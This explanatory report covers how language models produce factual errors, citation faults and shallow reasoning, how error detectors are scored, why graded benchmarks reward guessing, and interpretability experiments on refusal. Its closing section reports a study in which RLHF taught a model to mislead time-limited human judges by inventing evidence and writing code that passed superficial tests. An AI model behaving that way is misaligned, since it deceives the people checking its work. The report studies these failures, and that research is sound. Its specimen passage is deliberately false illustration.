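# Detecting factual errors and shallow reasoning in language model output

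## What counts as a factual error and as shallow reasoning

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, summarise documents and draft essays. The output is usually grammatical, orderly and confident, but it can contain false statements, citations of works that do not exist, incoherent arguments, and paragraphs with almost no content.

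A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for ordinary users, describes this process and adds that the result often reads like a person's writing because the probabilities come from real writing. If the text is "The astronomer who discovered Titan was", the likely continuations are names that people have written near the names of Saturn's moons. Several names fit that description, and the model doesn't look up the right one at any step. Products that search the web add the pages they find to the text. This makes a correct continuation more likely, but the model still picks each token in the same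 way.

A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined a Claude model's internal activity as it completed a rhyming couplet and found that it had chosen the rhyme word before it began the line. The gap between fluency and truth has more to do with training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model first learns from examples of fluent language that aren't labeled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but there is no pattern from which a model could work out a stranger's birthday. A model can therefore write fluently on every subject while lacking particular facts in each, and a sentence about a fact it lacks will read as smoothly as any other.

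### Kinds of fault

Researchers usually call a model's false statements *hallucinations*, but they do not agree on what the word covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many papers also count a model's expressions of doubt as hallucinations, although "I don't know" is an abstention and misleads nobody. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the model's evidence does not support, which are two different faults.

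A *factual error* is a false statement. A *faithfulness error* is a statement unsupported by the source the model received or cites, even if the statement is true. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of tests for hallucination detectors, makes the same distinction, as does the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

The number of Saturn's moons shows that a claim can be false even when its cited source supports it. Saturn had 293 confirmed moons as of June 2026, according to *Six Moons of Saturn* (Nemiroff and Bonnell, 2026), but in July NASA's web page *Saturn Moons* still listed 274. If an essay cites the NASA page, the claim that Saturn has 274 confirmed moons is supported but false, while the claim that it has 293 is true but unsupported. Software that works correctly will pass 274 and flag 293 if it compares the essay with the cited page, and will do the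 opposite if it consults an up-to-date catalogue.

The figure of 274 is also an *outdated fact*, a factual error that used to be true. An earlier version of NASA's page gave 146. Astronomers added 128 moons in March 2025 and another 11 a year later, bringing the total to 285, as *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn* reported. A model whose training text ends in 2024 has learned 146 from good sources.

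An output has a *missing caveat* when it states a finding without a condition or doubt that the source included. This error is easy to overlook because every remaining word may come straight from the source. Some test sets have labels for similar errors. For example, Belikova and Rykov list one for dialogue summaries that separates "nuanced meaning shift" from plain contradiction.

Citations can fail in two main ways. A *fabricated reference* points to a work, court case or page that does not exist. A failure of *content grounding* cites a real source for a claim the source does not contain. Some faulty citations are harder to classify. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests citation checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries with 14 types of fault, including real authors attached to an invented title, titles a word or two away from a real one, and real papers assigned to the wrong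 conference. Conferences have not agreed on whether the wrong-conference type counts as a hallucinated citation, and the answer affects which checker performs best. This report does not count it as one, because the work exists and the entry contains a factual error about it. All of these checks concern bibliographic details, so a person or program still has to read a real paper to learn whether it contains the claim.

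The remaining faults are in reasoning. *Shallow reasoning* is text that has the form of an argument but whose steps do not support its conclusion, or that does little more than restate the question. An *invalid step* draws a conclusion that could be false even if every premise were true. A *circular argument* assumes its conclusion, usually in different words. It is logically valid, since any statement follows from itself, but it gives no reason to believe the conclusion. *Padding* is text that a reader could skip without missing any information. Researchers have begun to measure it as part of what they call slop.

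Fact-checking alone will not find shallow reasoning, because an invalid argument may have true premises and a true conclusion, and padding often contains no claim specific enough to check.

### A specimen passage

The following passage is made up for illustration. One of its six sentences is sound.

> (1) Titan, the largest moon of Saturn, is slightly larger than the planet Mercury. (2) Giovanni Cassini discovered it in 1655, and it is one of Saturn's 146 known moons. (3) In 2025 Petricca and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a global ocean of liquid water lies beneath its surface. (4) Marlowe and Quist, writing in the *Journal of Saturnian Oceanography* in 2024, put the depth of that ocean at 80 kilometres. (5) Titan has liquid water, and life needs liquid water, so there is life on Titan. (6) All of this makes Titan a truly remarkable world, and it deserves further study because it is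 well worth studying.

Only sentence 1 is sound. Nemiroff and Bonnell give Titan a diameter of 5,150 kilometres, slightly more than Mercury's. Sentence 1 is included because, without it, a checker that flags every sentence would look perfect.

Sentence 2 contains a factual error and an outdated fact. It gives the right year for Titan's discovery but names the wrong discoverer, who was Christiaan Huygens. The mistake is understandable because NASA's table credits Cassini with four of Saturn's other moons. The count of 146 moons is outdated, and *Saturn's moons and rings*, a page by the German space agency (DLR), gave 293 in October 2026. A single verdict on the sentence would be of little use because it mixes true and false claims, so many checkers begin by splitting a text into single claims.

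Sentence 3 cites a real paper, *Titan’s strong tidal dissipation precludes a subsurface ocean* (Petricca, Vance, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), for a claim that the paper's title contradicts. Earlier researchers had read Titan's strong response to Saturn's tides as evidence of an ocean. The new analysis instead points to ice with layers of slush and small pockets of water (summarised in Caltech's *Saturn's Moon Titan May Not Have Global Ocean*, 2025). NASA's Dragonfly mission will test this further. Even if it finds an ocean, sentence 3 will still be a faithfulness error, because the cited paper did not report one.

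Sentence 4 cites a fabricated reference. The authors, article and journal are all invented, so the depth of 80 kilometres is unsupported. A search for the journal would expose the fabrication, but an invented article in a real journal takes more work to detect.

Sentence 5 omits a caveat and contains an invalid step. According to the paper's abstract, the icy layer "probably hosts liquid water pockets", but sentence 5 leaves out "probably". The argument would be invalid even with that word restored, because it treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Fire needs oxygen, for example, but a room that contains oxygen is not necessarily on fire.

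Sentence 6 begins with padding and ends with a circular argument, because "deserves further study" and "well worth studying" are the same claim. A reader could not use a reference work to refute that claim.

### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors give a statement a higher score the more likely it seems to be faulty, and flag every statement that scores above a threshold. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty statements that the detector flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound statements that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both measures but can't reduce either, so neither means much without the other. For example, a program that flags every statement has a sensitivity of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

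*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a random faulty item a higher score than a random sound one. Suppose three faulty statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The faulty statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a faulty and a sound statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

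AUROC does not depend on how common faults are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but easy to read too much into. The user of a detector wants to know its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of statements that are faulty.

Take 1,000 claims of which 50 are false, and a detector that catches 90% of false claims and clears 90% of true ones.

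| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 claims the detector flags, 45 are false. It misses 5 other false claims. A person who checks only the flagged claims can therefore find nine tenths of the errors by reading 140 claims instead of 1,000. But each flag still needs checking, because about two thirds of them are wrong.

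The general formula, with $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If half the claims were false, the same detector's flags would be right 90% of the time. If only 1% were false, they would be right about 8% of the time. With 50 false claims in 1,000, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than raising sensitivity does. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises precision from 32% to about 83%, while increasing sensitivity from 90% to 100% raises it only to 34%.

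Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect in financial data, where detections can be checked against official records. They tested one rule, which detects economic announcements from price movements, on three sets of candidate dates. When every candidate was a real announcement, none of the rule's detections were false. When 82% were real, 9% of detections were false, and when about 10% were real, 82% were false. Someone who had tested the rule only on the first two sets would have expected about 95% of its detections on the third to be correct, but only 18% were.

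Citation checking has the same problem, because most references are genuine. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger calculated what share of each tool's flags would be right if 2% of references were faulty. The older model Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest share among the independent tools, at about 16%. It catches 48% of faulty entries and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 92% of faulty entries but wrongly flags 16% of valid ones, so by the same calculation about 10% of its flags would be right. Which tool is preferable depends on whether it is worse to miss a fabrication or to waste an hour checking valid references.

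Some published detector scores depend on the base rate of errors. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. On one model, a method called RadFlag had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, but scored 0.73 on a measure based on precision. The base rate inflated the second score, because 76.5% of that model's answers were labeled as hallucinations. Test design affects detector scores in other ways too, so scores from different tests are rarely comparable.

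### Detecting errors is not detecting machine authorship

"AI detectors" mostly estimate who wrote a text, and they have become very good at it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemini 4 Carbon one document at a time with a simple prompt. It identified 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 matched it on machine-written texts and flagged none of the human ones. False alarms this rare nearly eliminate the base-rate problem. If 50 of 1,000 texts came from a model, these rates imply about 48 correct flags and usually no wrong ones. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though nobody could confirm who had written them.

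Scores from AI-text detectors do not measure truth. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a score of "98% AI-generated" may stand for a probability, the fraction of the text that looks machine-written, or some rescaled output of the software. None of these is the probability that a statement in the text is false. Schnell also recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 12%. Those detectors are out of date, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows that a change in wording can change a detector's verdict without making an essay's claims any truer.

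Even a perfect authorship detector can pass a false sentence and flag a true one. It would pass an astronomer's unaided claim, based on outdated notes from 2024, that Saturn has 146 moons, and flag a chatbot's claim, based on a current catalogue, that it has 293.

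## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model that lacks a fact could output "I don't know", but it often outputs a specific falsehood instead. In a September 2025 OpenAI paper, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang explained this in two steps. Pretraining, the first stage of training, leads to some false statements even if the training text contains none. Later stages then fail to remove them, because most tests of language models give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) restates the argument and adds an experiment on scoring. In the title, "hallucinations" means plausible factual errors.

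In the 2025 paper's opening example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Pretraining adjusts a model until it gives high probabilities to text that people wrote. The result is a *base model*, which can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Kalai and colleagues' theorem is about base models.

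A model that always outputs "I don't know" never makes errors, and neither does one that only copies sentences from an error-free training set. To explain why pretraining produces neither kind of model, the researchers compared generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Suppose that every plausible text is either valid or an error, and that the training text is all valid. Now make a test in which half the items come from the same distribution as the training text and half are errors picked at random. A base model can take this test without further training, because it gives every text a probability. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the model "accepts" a text when it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

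$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and those texts' share of the training distribution.

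The proof deals separately with the two ways to misjudge an item. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, while the error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The model therefore writes the error at least twice as often as it comes up in the test. The case where the model rejects valid texts relies on calibration. If those texts make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test, then 20% of a calibrated model's output must be texts that it rejects. Rejected valid texts can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, because each has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. The rest of the 20% is errors.

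In an invented example, every text states the birthday of one of 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, and the training sample covers only 800 of the people. A calibrated model that has learned all the names will state one of the 800 learned birthdays 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it will guess a birthday for one of the remaining 200 people, with all 365 dates equally likely, so each such statement has a probability of 1 in 365,000. That is just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the model rejects all of these statements, including the 200 true ones, and misjudges 10% of the test. By the theorem, at least 19.7% of its output must be false, and the actual figure is 19.9%.

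The same model could avoid every error by repeating only the 800 birthdays it has learned. But then it would give a probability of 100% to statements that make up 80% of the training distribution, so $\delta$ would be 20 percentage points and the lower bound would vanish. Replacing the guesses with "I don't know" would have the same effect if the training text never contained that phrase. Under the theorem, the model must therefore either make errors or be miscalibrated.

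Pretraining favours calibration because of the loss it minimises. This is usually cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over real texts $x$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the model's probability for the text. The loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something people write. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of this loss when one scales the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not finished. Consistent with this, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after post-training.

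### Facts that appear only once

Because nobody can directly count the birthdays missing from a training set, we need a way to estimate how often new ones will come up. Alan Turing devised one: the chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will be of people whose birthdays have not appeared.

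Kalai and colleagues call this share the *singleton rate*. Their second theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in the data could reveal, and allows for questions and abstentions. For $N$ training examples with singleton rate $sr$, and at least $m$ wrong answers to every question, any training method gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta .$$

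For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion training examples, a calibrated model must answer at least 18.9% of birthday questions wrongly. A companion result shows that some calibrated model would have an error rate of about 20%, so this lower bound is close to the best possible. With a million examples, the correction terms are much larger and the lower bound falls to 7.7%.

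Singletons, the birthdays that appear only once in the training data, matter because they indicate how many other people's birthdays never appeared. A model can still get a singleton right if it memorised the birthday from a single obituary.

The floor on the error rate is zero for facts that every source repeats. Models rarely misstate the capitals of countries or Einstein's birthday. Many texts name Huygens as the discoverer of Titan, so the specimen passage's error on that point would need a different explanation.

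*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already connected Turing's estimate to false output, in a setting without questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this result assumes all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, or that their probabilities differ by at most a fixed factor. In the basic form of the result, the error term also grows with the size of the training set until the bound rules nothing out. Avoiding this requires a further assumption about how probable individual facts are.

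The newer theorems assume that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the questions in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between singletons, calibration and false output.

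These results rule out the popular explanation that models make false statements only because the internet is full of them. They also help predict which facts a base model will get wrong. They cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a chatbot in use, because post-training has changed its calibration, it may search the web, and its users do not ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them.

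A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. Books and articles appear repeatedly in reference lists, personal web pages and CVs, so few should be singletons. Yet fabricated references have been one of the best-known faults of language models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the form of the model may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest example of a poor fit between model and task is letter counting. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

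### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where a base model would invent a date, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Most award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. However unsure the model is, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

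The researchers checked ten benchmarks that popular leaderboards used in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some false statements.

Accuracy alone can mislead because it does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, answered 20.6% and 16.0% correctly. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions it did not get right.

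The remedy is an old one from school examinations. India's JEE deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - (1-p)L$ from answering, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the penalty must therefore be

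$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Confidence threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

With a confidence threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it does better to abstain. Under plain accuracy, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the same model has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers, so it should guess.

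Research on language models had already included penalties for wrong answers before Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. Without a stated penalty, a model cannot determine whether to be cautious or give its best guess, and a developer cannot determine which model is best. They also want these rules in the main benchmarks for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, because a separate honesty test has little influence when dozens of other tests reward guessing.

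The experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The shares below are calculated from the published scores for questions that did not mention a scoring rule.

| Model | Right, wrong, no answer | The same with the consistency check |
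|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the version with the check scored higher for every model at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is partly due to the design, because at that penalty the check picked the better of the two answers and did not abstain.

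### A test that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark that follows part of this advice. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has one short answer. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

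The models have no web access or other tools. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but give no penalty, so this is not an open rubric. If $c$ answers are correct, $i$ incorrect and $p$ partly correct, and the model abstains $a$ times, then

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct. It measures factual errors, since the models receive no source.

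In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that abstained every time would have come fourth with a score of 0. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Scores have since risen a lot, even though the current version of the test, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its responses are wrong, out of the 21% that are not fully correct. That makes its hallucination rate about 57%, or between 51% and 63% given the rounding of the published figures. The lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

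Fable's 57% rate covers only the 21 questions in 100 that the model does not answer correctly, so the figure does not mean that more than half of its answers are false. The table compares Fable with an invented model that abstains far more.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
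| Invented cautious model | 40 | 6 | 54 | 34 | 10% |

When either model gives a definite answer, it is wrong about 13% of the time. Their hallucination rates differ so much because the cautious model abstains on most of the questions it cannot answer, while Fable attempts most of them. Even a model with little knowledge can have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest on the board, at 8%. OpenAI's researchers had given a similar example, in which a model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, but one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

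The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be right and leaves it unchanged at exactly 50%. The change from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came very close to this break-even point on the older question set. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is nearly two more right answers and nearly two more wrong ones per 100 questions, and the net score did not change. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 on the benchmark although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

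A threshold of 50% may suit a pub quiz, but someone looking up a drug dose would want a much higher one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might instead lower the threshold to 33% by halving the penalty, so that constant abstention would no longer rank so well.

### Is grading really the cause?

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests encourage guessing because developers choose training data, methods and finished models by their test scores, so a habit that raises scores will survive. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that scoring by accuracy would count against a useful technique. It does not show that any company rejected one for that reason. OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way except for the penalty on wrong answers, and then compare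 how often they guess.

The experiment also suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. Stating the penalty did change the models' behaviour. With a penalty of 1, mentioning it in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, even with the penalty stated, all four models without the consistency check answered too often and scored below zero, which is worse than if they had always abstained. Earlier training may have left them with a habit of guessing, or they may have been unable to estimate their chances of being right well enough. Experiments on the internal circuits that govern refusal can help distinguish these explanations.

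Leaderboards have begun to penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience, which has such a penalty, as one of nine tests in the company's main index of model ability. If models guess because scoring rewards it, hallucination rates should fall as developers compete on such scores, though a penalty of one point would still reward guessing whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

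### Are false statements inevitable?

Some of the mathematical results that seem to imply language models will always hallucinate establish very little, because they don't show how often it will happen, which is what matters in practice. As Kalai and Vempala noted in 2023, any model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write a false one, but that could happen only once in a billion years.

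*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that must go beyond its training examples will either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. A system that abstains is in effect accepting incomplete coverage, which is a worthwhile trade-off for many purposes.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that every system must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions those cover and output "I don't know" to everything else. If the database were correct, the program would never state a falsehood. Their theorem does not apply to it because it would be a poor model of human language. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. Gemini 4 Carbon,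 a current model, has reached a hallucination rate of 4% on difficult questions without outside help.

Search also weakens the theorem about arbitrary facts. A birthday missing from the training set may be on a web page, and a model that finds the page doesn't need to guess. But some birthdays are not on any page, a search can return the wrong person, and looking things up does not prevent mistakes in counting or arithmetic. When a search fails, guessing still scores better than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading. Tests such as HalluHard measure how often models with web access still make unsupported claims.

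### Would people accept a model that often abstains?

A developer might worry that users would abandon a chatbot that kept declining to answer. With the consistency check, GPT-5 gave no answer to 44% of the SimpleQA questions, up from 7% without it. Of the 37 extra abstentions per 100 questions, about 30 replaced wrong answers and 7 replaced right ones. The check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. But users see only that the model didn't answer, and can't tell which of the missing answers would have been right.

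These figures probably overstate how often a cautious model would abstain in everyday use, because SimpleQA asks obscure questions, such as which years a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president. Besides abstaining, a model that is unsure of a date can answer "sometime in autumn", ask which person the user means, or label its answer as a best guess. Right-or-wrong grading gives these responses no credit unless the guess turns out to be correct, and the categories of right, wrong and abstain do not capture them well.

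Kalai and colleagues respond to this worry by proposing that a model's caution depend on the stakes. A model that follows stated confidence thresholds could guess freely for a crossword and abstain for a prescription, so nobody would have to set one level of caution for every purpose. They acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, which weakens the proposal. A model would usually have to infer from the question how much a wrong answer would matter, and an open rubric does not test that ability because it states the threshold.

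## Experiments on how errors arise inside models

Researchers can change part of a model's internal activity or training and observe how its output changes. These experiments test whether models guess from habit or because they misjudge what they know.

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. These numbers are its *activations*. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that tends to appear with a particular topic or property, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. One way to find features is to train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers can then *steer* the model by adding more of one pattern while it runs:

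$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $d$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. If the output changes as predicted, and a random pattern of the same size has less effect, then the pattern helps to cause the behaviour and does not merely accompany it.

### Familiar names and the default to decline

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it has no facts about. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did, then looked for features that separated the two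 groups well in all four categories.

The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. Both came from the base model, so they formed during pretraining, before any training to decline questions.

The researchers then steered the chat version of the smaller model as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unfamiliar-name feature made it decline almost every time, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but sometimes led the model to give a false answer. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented facts about him when this feature was added. The added features were about twice as large as the model's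 normal activations, so they could have had effects that never occur in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by altering the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the unfamiliar-name pattern, and refusals fell sharply. Effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features seem to control how the model retrieves facts. Some parts of the network copy information from a name to the place where the answer will begin, and they copy less from unfamiliar names. Adding the unfamiliar-name feature weakened this copying even for familiar names. The smaller Gemma model's own reports were a poor guide to its knowledge, because when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar ones. Researchers also use internal signals of this kind to detect errors.

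Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude suggests that the model declines to answer by default in a chat. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model has no facts about. When the question was an unfinished sentence with no chat formatting, the model completed it with "pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and declined. Features that promote a refusal were active in chats generally, and features for known names and known answers suppressed them. For Michael Jordan, this suppression allowed the model to answer "basketball".

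Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" in place of an answer. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

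The same study traced an error that arose without any steering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude declined without any intervention.

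The Karpathy error suggests that a familiar name switched off Claude's tendency to decline. A familiar name is a reasonable sign that a model has some facts about a person, but not that it has the particular fact in question. If this mechanism is common, models should invent details most often about half-known subjects, such as a famous author's minor papers. That would help explain why models produce false references even though real titles appear many times in their training text. One traced example can't establish how many false references arise this way.

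### How preference training can reward convincing errors

Many developers use human preferences in post-training. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well when people can tell which answer is better. If they can't check the facts in the time they have, a convincing error may get a higher reward than an awkward but correct answer.

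*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to spot a model's errors. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether the model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. The model answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems. Training made its answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. The trained model selected or invented evidence for its answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried on them.

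This is good evidence that the training caused the effect, because it was the only difference between the two versions. The size of the effect depends on the time limit, since people with an hour and a search engine would catch more of the errors.

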